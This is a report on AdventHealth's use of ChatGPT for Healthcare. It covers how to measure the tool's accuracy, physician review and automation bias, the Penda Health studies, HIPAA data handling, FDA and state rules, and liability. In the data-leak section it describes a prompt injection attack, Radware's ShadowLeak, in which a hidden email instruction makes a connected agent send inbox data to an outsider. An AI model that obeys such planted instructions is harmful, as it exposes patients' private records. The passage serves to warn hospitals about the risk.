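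Review time is much easier to measure than wrong decisions. Suppose reviews average ten minutes and typically vary by about six minutes either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-minute difference, AdventHealth would need roughly 570 cases in each group, or a little over a week's work at 1,000 cases a week. Detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 cases per group. If an independent doctor spent ten minutes on each case, the second reviews would take more than 730 hours. That is about five and a half weeks of the time saved in Purinton's example, which is a lot but reasonable for a tool that AdventHealth plans to use for years.

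A single trial might not stay valid for long. Afshar and Baumann point out that a vendor can change an AI scribe without notice, so the product in week 15 may not be the one clinicians used in week 2. Wisconsin therefore keeps checking its documentation data for sudden changes. OpenAI updates its models too, so an AdventHealth result from the spring could already be out of date. After the main study, AdventHealth could keep assigning a random 5% of cases to review without ChatGPT. At 1,000 cases a week and eight minutes each, this would take less than seven hours of doctors' time a week.

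## How accurate is it, and do people catch its mistakes?

In two recent tests that OpenAI ran on health records, doctors rated about 99% of ChatGPT's work safe, which is a lower standard than complete and correct. In its announcements about AdventHealth, OpenAI doesn't report how often staff there find errors. AdventHealth relies on its doctors to check ChatGPT's work and make the final decision. Their checks should catch invented facts more reliably than missing ones, because a doctor can see an invented fact in the summary and question it.

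### OpenAI's tests on health records

OpenAI published the more relevant test on 1 September, when it released the Epic connection. Physicians evaluated ChatGPT's responses in 27 clinical uses of chart data, such as preparing for a visit, reviewing medications and writing a handoff summary for the next team. Across 4,363 ratings, they judged 99.1% of responses safe. The remaining 0.9% is about 39 ratings, possibly of fewer responses, since several doctors may have rated the same one.

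OpenAI doesn't say which uses the 39 unsafe ratings came from. The average use had about 162 ratings. If the unsafe ratings were spread evenly, each use would have one or two. If they all came from one average-sized use, which is unlikely, about a quarter of its ratings would be unsafe. A hospital that mainly wants ChatGPT for one job therefore needs the result for that job. OpenAI names only four of the 27 uses, and reviewing hospital stays for payment isn't one of them. It also doesn't name the model it tested. The test was finished before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so customers may now have a better model.

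In the November test, GPT-6 Astra acted as a computer-use agent, working through tasks in a simulated health record inbox, such as the child's ibuprofen instructions described earlier. According to Pennic, reviewers rated its actions safe in 99% of 325 tasks, or all but about three. If the tasks were a random sample of such work, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.7%. Doctors rated the agent "very helpful" or "extremely helpful" in 93% of 646 assessments.

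OpenAI ran the models at their maximum reasoning effort, which gives them the most computation for each task. A hospital that chose a lower setting might get worse results. Its software may also be harder for the models to use than the simulation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built a test of computer-use agents covering 18 clinical scenarios, describe the agents' reliability in medical software as "largely unvalidated". They argue that tests should check for safety as well as whether the agent finishes the task. For example, an agent could send a referral to the right clinic but attach the wrong patient's scan.

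### What "safe" leaves out

OpenAI's September announcement doesn't define "safe". In ordinary use, a response is safe if acting on it is unlikely to harm the patient. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists safety separately from accuracy, clarity, completeness and appropriate caution, so the company evidently considers it distinct from them.

The difference matters especially in payment reviews. In the invented pneumonia case, a summary that left out the 86% oxygen reading probably wouldn't harm the patient medically, because the staff treating her already knew about it. A doctor could reasonably rate the summary safe even though it lacked the best evidence for inpatient payment.

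In a separate test of accuracy, OpenAI had physicians review hundreds of responses to difficult clinical questions. For each of five connected data sources, they rated more than 93% of responses "good" or better for accuracy. The safety and accuracy tests used different questions, so the 6-point difference between their results doesn't measure how many responses are safe but inaccurate. The results do suggest that accuracy was the harder standard to meet.

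Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, the free version for individual professionals, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations during their everyday work. OpenAI says they rated 99.6% of the responses both safe and accurate (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). If each conversation counts once, about 28 failed. However, doctors often look up things they don't know, and may not recognise a wrong answer when they do.

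Other tests of AI summaries have given much worse results. Diaz (2026) reports in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that a study in Nature found safety gaps in 17% of the summaries written by Google's personal health agent. That result isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's because Google's agent is a different product with a different purpose. The definition of a safety gap also matters, since a reviewer who counts every missing warning will find far more gaps than one who counts only dangerous advice.

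Missing information was also the main weakness of the AI-written prior authorization letters discussed earlier.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's best-known medical test is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. OpenAI created it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The conversations cover emergencies, global health and five other areas, and answers are scored on accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions.

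Doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, which lists what a good answer should include or avoid and gives each item a number of points. A language model then checks the answer against the list:

**Score = points earned ÷ maximum possible points**

Suppose a man taking a diuretic asks what to do about muscle cramps. A rubric might give five points for suggesting a potassium test, three for asking about his other medicines and two for saying which symptoms are urgent. It might deduct five for telling him to start potassium tablets before he is tested. An answer that suggests the test and asks about his medicines scores 8 out of 10, or 80%. If it also tells him to start the tablets before the test, it scores 30%.

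A HealthBench score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the answers are wrong, since many could be correct but leave out something useful. A high average can also include a few dangerous answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of research, reports that worst-case performance was a third lower than the average, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Those models are now more than a year old, but a hospital should still ask for worst-case results as well as averages.

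HealthBench is a better guide to how well ChatGPT answers medical questions than to how well it summarises a chart. A question in a chat is usually a few sentences long, while a hospital chart can contain hundreds of notes, some copied from the day before with old errors still in them. ChatGPT could summarise such a chart faithfully and repeat those errors about the patient.

### The Penda Health studies

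The largest studies of an OpenAI model in everyday patient care come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that runs in the background while a clinical officer fills in the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for a moderate concern. For a serious concern, it shows a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

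*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Independent physicians checked a selection of the records for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Seven of the study's 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked at Penda.

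These are relative reductions. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together, the figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35 to 29 in every 100 visits and treatment errors from about 55 to 48, so errors were still very common with the tool.

The reviewers worked from the written record, which makes the result harder to interpret. If AI Consult reminded a clinician to write down a question they had already asked the patient, the record would look better even if the care was the same. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

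The researchers also had language models look for errors. GPT-4.1 found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians found 13%. It isn't clear which figure is more accurate, but the gap is a reason for caution about tests in which one AI system grades another, including HealthBench.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial. None of its authors lists an affiliation with OpenAI, although three are from Penda. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

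Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But the clinicians with the tool were unevenly spread across the clinics, seeing 329 of the 353 patients at one and only 90 of 675 at another. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that the tool prevented treatment failures. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

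Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes when the clinician had AI. The researchers consider this strong evidence of better care, but it is also consistent with some of the gain coming from better notes.

Both studies tested older technology. Penda used GPT-4o in the first study and an almost identical tool in the trial. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scores 32.0% on HealthBench, while o3, released in April 2025, scores 59.8%. The models in ChatGPT for Healthcare are newer than o3 and would probably give better advice, but clinicians might not follow it.

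### Do clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It could undermine AdventHealth's safeguard that doctors make the final decision, because a doctor might sign whatever ChatGPT drafts without judging whether it is right.

In the Penda trial, clinicians ignored good AI advice more often than they followed bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, followed it partly in 573, and ignored it in 232.

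The panel then judged whether each clinician had been right to follow or not follow the advice, and decided that 716 of the 1,000 decisions were unjustified. In at least 439 of these, the clinician wrongly disregarded some or all of a good piece of advice, so automation bias can't explain most of them. That count excludes all 195 cases of full agreement and every case of neutral or bad advice, which together could account for at most 277 of the unjustified decisions.

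iAfrica reports that two patients died during the earlier Penda study and that following the AI's alerts might have prevented both deaths.

AdventHealth's physician advisors read a finished, confident draft from ChatGPT, whereas Penda's clinicians write first and a pop-up interrupts them if the tool detects a problem. Busy people often dismiss interruptions, and Penda had to adjust its tool because early versions showed too many red alerts. But a Penda clinician who ignores an alert keeps their own work. Automation bias is likely to be a bigger problem at AdventHealth, because a doctor who ignores a doubt about the draft keeps ChatGPT's work instead.

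How much harm it does depends on two numbers:

**Errors that get through = cases × share of drafts with a serious error × share of those errors the doctor misses**

The table applies this to Purinton's example of 1,000 tasks a week. The error and detection rates are invented, because AdventHealth hasn't published its own.

| Drafts with a serious error | Doctor catches 90% | Doctor catches 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
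| 5% | 5 errors a week get through | 25 |
| 1% | 1 | 5 |

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that get through. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% but doctors become less careful and catch half the errors instead of nine in ten, five errors still get through in a week of 1,000 cases. Doctors are likely to become somewhat less careful, because it is hard to keep looking closely for something that almost never happens. A physician advisor who spends 20 hours a week reviewing 50 cases would see a serious error about every eight hours of reviewing at the higher rate, but only one every two weeks at the lower rate.

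### Would a tired doctor do better alone?

Doctors make mistakes without AI too, so ChatGPT is fairly judged against a physician advisor working alone, perhaps at the end of a long day with a long chart. If that doctor misses an important fact in 5% of charts and ChatGPT misses one in 2%, the hospital is better off with ChatGPT even if nobody catches any of its omissions.

Some evidence supports this view. The Penda results imply that clinicians without AI made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits. OpenAI has also compared its models with doctors on HealthBench Professional, a harder test based on clinicians' work. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

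Neither comparison closely matches AdventHealth's situation. Penda's clinical officers have much less training than American physicians and see patients with a wide range of illnesses. OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and tested its own product on it, and the test doesn't cover work inside a hospital's health record. Doctors also rarely write the long, chat-style answers that HealthBench rewards, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged when it published the original test. A physician advisor may write a less thorough answer to a stranger's question than ChatGPT does, but be better at noticing that a nurse's note contradicts a doctor's.

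In OpenAI's early HealthBench results, doctors in September 2024 could improve the answers of the models then available by editing them, The Decoder reports. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 were scoring higher than doctors' answers. As models improve, a doctor's general medical knowledge probably adds less to a draft. The doctor's access to the chart is still useful, because the model can't correct an omission if it never received the relevant note.

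A model's mistakes may also be more alike than people's. A physician advisor who skips the nurses' notes one day affects a few cases, but if ChatGPT tends to give those notes too little weight, the same mistake could happen at every AdventHealth hospital that uses it for this work. But the hospital can find a repeated error by checking a sample of cases, then fix the prompt for everyone.

### How long does a proper check take?

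Checking a summary can take almost as long as writing one, because the only sure way to find out what is missing is to read the chart. In a hypothetical ten-minute review, a doctor spends six minutes reading the chart, one applying the payment criteria and three writing the rationale. With ChatGPT, the doctor would still spend a minute on the criteria, plus a minute reading and correcting the draft. Reading the full chart to look for omissions would bring the total to eight minutes. Checking only the draft's 12 facts against the chart could be faster, but the doctor might not notice what the draft left out.

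| How the doctor checks the draft | Total time | Invented facts | Missing facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads only the draft | 2 minutes | Catches implausible ones | Catches obvious gaps |
| Follows a link for each fact (5 seconds each) | 3 minutes | Catches most | Catches a few by luck |
| Searches the chart for each fact (20 seconds each) | 6 minutes | Catches most | Catches a few more by luck |
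| Reads the whole chart | 8 minutes | Catches most | Catches most |

A doctor who reads the whole chart to check ChatGPT's draft saves two minutes, all from writing. If the chart takes 12 minutes to read, the review takes 14 minutes with ChatGPT and 16 without it, so the doctor saves only an eighth of the time. Going back and forth between the draft and the chart could easily use up those two minutes.

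The first row matches Purinton's hypothetical cut from ten minutes to two. On these assumptions, a doctor could finish in two minutes only by trusting the draft, unless the chart was very short or the doctor already knew the case.

The Epic connection's links to chart entries make the second row possible. They are an improvement, especially for checking numbers, dates and drug doses. But a link can only support a statement that ChatGPT has made, so if ChatGPT leaves out the oxygen reading, no link will alert the doctor to the omission. A page full of working links may even make the doctor less likely to look for gaps.

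The physician advisors in OpenAI's May customer story didn't have these links yet. They could have asked ChatGPT to quote the relevant sentence from the chart with its date and time, which would have made it quicker to search the chart. They would still have needed to check the quotation, since a model can misquote.

A hospital can vary the check from case to case. If ChatGPT finds strong evidence for an inpatient stay, the doctor can verify those few facts and look briefly for anything that contradicts them. If it finds none, the doctor should read more of the chart, because ChatGPT may have missed some. Oxygen readings, vital signs and nurses' notes from the hours before the admission order would be sensible places to start. This would take longer than two minutes for the doubtful cases and much less than eight for the clear ones.

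Another option, suggested by Penda's approach, is for the physician advisor to read the chart and make a provisional decision before seeing ChatGPT's summary, then have ChatGPT look for facts the advisor missed. This would save less time than reading the summary first, but the advisor would have an independent opinion to compare with the draft. It would suit expensive or disputed cases better than routine ones.

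Hospital leaders don't seem ready to trust the Epic connection as soon as it is switched on. In *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*, Bruce (2026) reports that Cedars-Sinai's chief information officer, Craig Kwiatkowski, and leaders of four other health systems gave it a conditional welcome. Hospitals need to test the connection locally because their charts, abbreviations and Epic settings differ from those in OpenAI's tests.

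### What has AdventHealth published about errors?

AdventHealth doesn't appear to have published error rates or other quality data for its use of ChatGPT. It probably checks its summaries internally, given Purinton's background in audit, but outsiders can't tell what it has found.

The most useful figure would be the share of summaries with a serious omission or invention, based on doctors comparing a random sample with the full charts. To be reasonably confident that this share is below 1%, AdventHealth would need to check about 300 summaries and find no serious errors. Penda audited only 100 cases from an early version of its tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%. In the later trial, 4.2% of the red alerts that the panel reviewed contained advice that was at least somewhat unsafe or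 inappropriate. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tool had changed by then and red alerts aren't typical of all its output.

To measure how many errors doctors catch, which an audit of summaries wouldn't show, AdventHealth could add known mistakes to practice cases, such as a wrong date, an invented test result or a missing oxygen reading, and ask physician advisors to review them as usual. If 20 doctors each reviewed 30 cases, six of which contained a mistake, AdventHealth would have 120 chances to see whether a doctor noticed. At ten minutes a case, the exercise would take 100 hours in total. The doctors would probably be more careful than usual if they knew it was a test, so the result would be an optimistic estimate. AdventHealth would still learn whether doctors miss omissions more often than invented details, and which parts of the chart they should check themselves.

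## What happens to patient data, and which rules apply?

When an AdventHealth employee gives ChatGPT part of a patient's chart, OpenAI receives a copy and by default keeps it until someone deletes it. OpenAI promises not to train its models on the text. HIPAA allows this, usually without the patient's permission, if the hospital has a business associate agreement (BAA) with OpenAI. Under OpenAI's standard terms, the hospital has to do most of the practical work of preventing a leak and bears nearly all the responsibility if someone acts on a wrong answer.

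AdventHealth hasn't published its contract. A customer of its size may well have negotiated better terms than the standard ones.

### From the chart to OpenAI and back

In the invented pneumonia case, a nurse recorded that the patient's oxygen level fell to 86% at 11 a.m. Suppose a physician advisor pastes that note into ChatGPT.

The hospital decides who may do this. OpenAI's standard healthcare addendum, a November 2024 template that includes the BAA, requires users to have the training and any licence needed for their health care work, which includes billing and claims as well as medicine. A physician advisor would qualify, as would a billing clerk whose job needs no licence.

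OpenAI encrypts the note in transit and in storage, according to privacy commitments it updated on the day it launched the product (OpenAI, 2026). Customers can control their encryption keys (OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*) and choose a storage region. If a hospital withdraws its key, the stored text should become unreadable. But OpenAI's systems have to decrypt the note to summarise it, so the key doesn't hide the text from OpenAI during normal use. OpenAI doesn't say who holds AdventHealth's keys or which region AdventHealth chose.

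Chats stay in a user's account indefinitely by default, according to OpenAI Academy, the company's training site. The owner of an Enterprise workspace can shorten this to as little as 90 days. Deleted conversations leave OpenAI's systems within 30 days unless the law requires OpenAI to keep them, according to its listing in Slack's app directory. With the shortest setting, a note pasted on 1 March would leave the workspace on 30 May and OpenAI's systems by 29 June.

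Deleting a chat doesn't delete a file that the user saved separately, and a file uploaded as reference material for a custom version of ChatGPT stays until someone deletes that version (OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*). If a physician advisor built such a version and uploaded a real chart as an example, the chart could still be there years later.

Besides the physician advisor, AdventHealth's administrators may be able to read, share or remove the conversation and see usage logs, under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November. A small authorised group of OpenAI employees may also be able to open conversations for specific reasons, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, an automated summary of OpenAI's policy. ConductAtlas also recorded a change in May that lets OpenAI keep deleted chats for more than 30 days where reasonably necessary to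 protect its services. No person reviewed the summary, so a hospital should check both points in its own contract.

The draft rationale then comes back to the physician advisor. OpenAI's addendum makes the hospital responsible for matching each answer to the right patient, which matters if a doctor has two patients with the same name open in different windows. The approved rationale also has to go into Epic. Under the BAA, OpenAI doesn't keep the hospital's official records, the ones a patient has a right to see and correct. If a patient asks OpenAI for them, the company only has to forward the request.

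OpenAI's product help page states without qualification that the company doesn't use content from ChatGPT for Healthcare to train its models. OpenAI's privacy commitments add "by default", which suggests that a customer could agree to something else. The template BAA doesn't mention model training, so a hospital would want the promise in its main services agreement.

### What the BAA requires

The main duties in OpenAI's template are these:

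| OpenAI must | The hospital must |
| --- | --- |
| Use PHI only as the contract or the law allows | Put PHI only into eligible services |
| Protect it with appropriate safeguards | Train staff in their obligations |
| Report breaches and other improper disclosures promptly | Obtain any patient permissions the law requires |
| Hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions | Test the product's accuracy for its own uses |
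| On request, certify after the contract ends that it has returned or destroyed all PHI | Never claim that a person wrote ChatGPT's output |

"Promptly" doesn't set a specific deadline. HIPAA gives a business associate up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the hospital, so a large customer has good reason to ask for a deadline of a few days.

The rule against claiming human authorship could come up in payment disputes. It doesn't require a physician advisor to volunteer that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of a rationale, but the advisor can't claim the rationale was all their own work if the insurer's doctor asks on a peer-to-peer call.

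The duty to test accuracy is probably the most demanding. A hospital has to test the product "in Customer's use cases", so citing OpenAI's own safety tests isn't enough. For AdventHealth, these use cases would include payment reviews.

### Which features are covered?

A hospital with a BAA still can't use every part of ChatGPT with patient data. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists what the agreement covers. The page has no fixed date, but the current version probably dates from November 2026. OpenAI published the first list, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026), on launch day, and coverage has grown a lot since then:

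| Feature | 8 January | Current list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical search | Covered | Covered |
| Web search | Covered, using OpenAI's own index | Covered, using OpenAI's own index |
| Codex | Not covered | Mostly covered |
| Agents | Not covered | Partly covered |
| Memory of past chats | Covered | "Shared memory" covered, "improved memory" not |
| Plugins and connectors | Covered | Covered, but not necessarily the outside service |
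| Tasks triggered by events in other apps | Not listed | Not covered |
| Browser use by cloud agents | Not listed | Not covered |

The last row applies to the MRI request described earlier. An agent that works through a Windows computer appears to be covered, but one that uses a browser on OpenAI's servers isn't. Until OpenAI changes the list, a hospital that wants an agent to enter a patient's diagnosis on an insurer's website would have to use the Windows kind.

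OpenAI turns off the features that aren't covered by default. An administrator can turn them on for work without PHI, such as budget planning, but must then make sure nobody uses them with PHI. Staff can't tell from the screen alone whether a feature is safe to use with a patient's chart.

Coverage under the BAA doesn't make every use of a feature lawful either. The current list of covered features includes publishing a website to the public internet, but if an employee published a page with patients' names on it, the hospital would still have a HIPAA breach.

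OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (27 March 2026) describes the hospital's duties in more detail. It covers the ordinary version of ChatGPT Enterprise, not ChatGPT for Healthcare, which has a separate guide, but many of the duties would be similar for both. The hospital manages sign-in, secures phones and laptops, monitors what staff do, and keeps its own backups. Staff must leave PHI out of support requests, so someone who reports a bad summary to OpenAI can't attach a screenshot of it.

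According to the March guide, a web search in ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise could send text to an outside search company, so AdventHealth staff couldn't use it with PHI. ChatGPT for Healthcare, which AdventHealth switched to, searches OpenAI's own index instead.

### Where could data still leak?

A breach could start at OpenAI or one of its suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied the names and email addresses of some API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The attacker didn't get any chats, which for a hospital would be far more sensitive than names and email addresses.

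Connections to other software are harder for a hospital to control. Under its service terms, OpenAI isn't responsible for data once ChatGPT has passed it to another company's app. If a doctor uses a plugin to send a patient's details to a scheduling company, the hospital needs a separate business associate agreement with that company. The 21 plugins OpenAI added in November could therefore create a lot of extra contract work.

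Connections also make prompt injection more dangerous. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and the AI system follows them as if they came from the user. In September 2025, the security company Radware described an attack it called ShadowLeak. If ChatGPT's research agent was connected to Gmail, a single email with hidden instructions could make it send personal information from the inbox to an outsider, without the user clicking on anything. The findings came from a test, not from known victims, and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time Radware published them. A hospital that connects ChatGPT to Outlook gives attackers a similar route to try, because anyone can email a hospital.

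Staff may also use a feature that isn't covered by mistake, or go back to a personal account because it has something the approved version lacks. No leak of AdventHealth patients' data through ChatGPT appears to have been publicly reported. But small mistakes would rarely become news, because HIPAA requires notifying the media only when a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state.

Lawsuits can stop OpenAI from deleting data on schedule. In 2025, a court ordered it to preserve deleted consumer chats as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. In response, OpenAI published its retention terms, which include an exception for data it is legally required to keep. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, but a future order might cover it.

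### Why the FDA doesn't review it

Software can legally be a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before companies may sell them. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, explains the test. To be excluded, the software has to meet four criteria:

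1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace it.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The table shows how these apply to two earlier examples, the chart summary for the woman with heart failure and the neurologist's question about a stroke patient.

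| Criterion | Chart summary | Possible diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No images, signals or patterns | Meets it if ChatGPT reads written results | Meets it if ChatGPT reads the radiologist's report and not the scan |
| Medical information | Meets it | Meets it |
| Supports judgement | Meets it, since FDA lists patient summaries as an example | Meets it, since the doctor gets several options to consider |
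| Basis can be checked | Meets it if the doctor can open the chart entries | Less certain |

The last answer is less certain because FDA recommends more than citations. It also recommends that the vendor describe in plain language how it developed and tested the software, and that the output identify missing information. A doctor can open the papers that ChatGPT cites but can't see why the model ranked one diagnosis above another. FDA's recommendations aren't binding, and a vendor may use another approach if it lets the doctor check the basis for the software's output.

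Small changes in the request can affect whether software counts as a device. A single oxygen reading of 86% counts as medical information. FDA treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern, and its examples of devices include software that analyses them for signs of deterioration. Software that raises an alarm about a possible stroke is also a device, because a doctor may not have time to check its reasoning. FDA connects this to automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations.

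Payment reviews are further from FDA's concerns. The same law separately excludes software for a hospital's administrative work, including claims and billing.

FDA loosened its guidance on clinical decision support software in January. Some companies and politicians had criticised the 2022 version for adding conditions that weren't in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA replaced it on 6 January without asking for public comment, National Law Review reports, and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where "only one option is clinically appropriate", provided the software meets the other criteria. FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so vendors have some room to interpret the term.

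OpenAI's service terms fit the test closely. They bar customers from using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images, heart traces or genetic sequences, and from relying "primarily or solely" on its output for decisions about a patient. In another clause, OpenAI says none of its services are intended for diagnosing or treating any condition. This is hard to reconcile with the product's help page, which suggests using it to "reason through differentials", or work out which of several diagnoses fits. The clause may help OpenAI in a legal dispute, but it doesn't describe how doctors use the product.

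### State laws

HIPAA applies in all nine of AdventHealth's states. Texas, Colorado, Illinois and Florida have further rules that could affect how it uses ChatGPT.

**Texas** has two disclosure laws in force. One of them, Senate Bill 1188, took effect in September 2025 and covers practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's records (Pierce, *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*). They must tell the patient that they use AI and review any records it creates (Texas Academy of Family Physicians, *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*). Penalties range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, and doctors can lose their licence (Texas Medical Association, *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*).

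House Bill 149 followed in January 2026. Under Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a provider that uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment" must notify patients by the date of the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. But the provider has to tell patients that they are *interacting* with AI, and a patient doesn't interact with a program that summarises their chart for a doctor. The law firm Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky". Holland & Knight (2025) reads the law more broadly, as a duty to disclose any use of AI in diagnosis or treatment.

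A Texas doctor who asks ChatGPT for possible diagnoses from a chart should therefore tell the patient, because Senate Bill 1188 clearly applies. A physician advisor who asks it to justify an inpatient bill probably isn't diagnosing anyone, and House Bill 149 doesn't make clear whether the patient must be told. The simplest solution is to add a sentence about AI use to every patient's admission paperwork. Only the state can enforce House Bill 149, and the attorney general must give a provider 60 days to fix a violation before suing. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the provider could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

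**Colorado** passed a broad AI law in 2024. The original text covers "high-risk" systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including those about health care and employment. Organisations that use these systems must assess the risk of discrimination and tell the people affected. The law exempts some AI recommendations that take effect only if a health care provider acts on them, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary chart summary. It would more clearly cover using ChatGPT to rank job applicants, and AdventHealth's HR staff have the tool. Lawmakers postponed the start to 30 June 2026 to allow time to rewrite the law, so a hospital should check the latest version before relying on the 2024 text.

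**Illinois** has restricted AI in therapy since August 2025. AI can't conduct therapy, make independent treatment recommendations, or produce therapy plans without direct oversight from a clinician (Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*). A therapist at an AdventHealth clinic there could have ChatGPT draft an appointment letter, or a treatment plan that the therapist reviews and approves. The therapist also needs the patient's written consent before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session.

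Since July 2023, **Florida** has required providers that use certified health record software to keep patient information in the continental United States, its territories or Canada, even when another company stores it for them. This may be why AdventHealth turned down the AI tool that would have stored data overseas, although Cashio doesn't mention the law. Texas Senate Bill 1188 requires providers to store health records in the United States (Becker's Hospital Review's *Texas regulates EHRs, AI use in care*). AdventHealth could meet both states' storage rules by choosing US storage for ChatGPT.

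The federal government wants fewer state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and he criticised Colorado's law by name in the same executive order. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress hasn't passed a general law to override state AI laws, so AdventHealth has to follow the state rules unless a court blocks them.

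### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It is voluntary, so a hospital can't lose its accreditation just for ignoring it. The guidance has seven parts:

- policies and a governance structure for AI
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
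- continuous monitoring of quality
- confidential reporting of AI-related safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- training for staff

AdventHealth has publicly described its committees, and OpenAI has described how AdventHealth's staff teach one another, but there is much less public information about monitoring and safety reports. The reporting recommendation could be especially useful for a product like ChatGPT. If doctors at one health system found that ChatGPT often missed nurses' notes, other hospitals could learn about the problem before it affected their patients.

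### Who is liable for a wrong summary?

The doctor and the hospital are the most likely to pay damages if a wrong summary harms a patient. Suppose ChatGPT's summary for the woman with heart failure leaves out her low potassium result, and her doctor increases her diuretic without checking the chart. Her potassium falls further and she develops a dangerous heart rhythm.

In a malpractice case, the main question would be whether a reasonably careful doctor would have checked the potassium. Blaming ChatGPT would be a weak defence, since the result was in the chart and OpenAI tells users in its terms to verify ChatGPT's answers. The hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. It could also be negligent itself, for example if it never tested the summaries or set review-time targets too short for doctors to check them.

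OpenAI's template disclaims responsibility for treatment, diagnosis and billing. The disclaimer binds the hospital, but the patient never signed it and could still sue OpenAI. She would face difficult questions, such as whether a language model legally counts as a product and whether the doctor's failure to check was the real cause of the harm. Courts have decided few cases on generative AI in medicine.

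The template also caps OpenAI's total liability under the healthcare addendum at $1 million or three times the hospital's annual payments to OpenAI, whichever is greater, but sets no such cap for the hospital. If a breach exposed the records of the roughly 4 million patients AdventHealth serves in a year, $1 million would come to 25 cents per patient, less than the postage to notify each of them by mail. If AdventHealth paid OpenAI a hypothetical $10 million a year, the cap would be $30 million, or $7.50 per patient. A large hospital system would have good reason to negotiate a higher cap for breaches.

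If an honest mistake in a payment review summary causes Medicare to overpay, the hospital normally just returns the money. But under the False Claims Act, a hospital that knowingly or recklessly submits false claims can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. One invented oxygen reading wouldn't meet that standard. A hospital that knew ChatGPT often invented findings, and kept billing from its drafts without checking them, would face a much greater risk of liability.

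### Must patients be told, and can they refuse?

In most of AdventHealth's states, patients probably have no general legal right to be told that a doctor used ChatGPT on their chart. Texas's disclosure laws and Illinois's consent rule for therapy are exceptions. HIPAA lets a hospital use patient information for treatment, payment (including payment reviews) and its own operations without asking the patient, and a business associate agreement (BAA) lets a contractor use it for the same purposes on the hospital's behalf.

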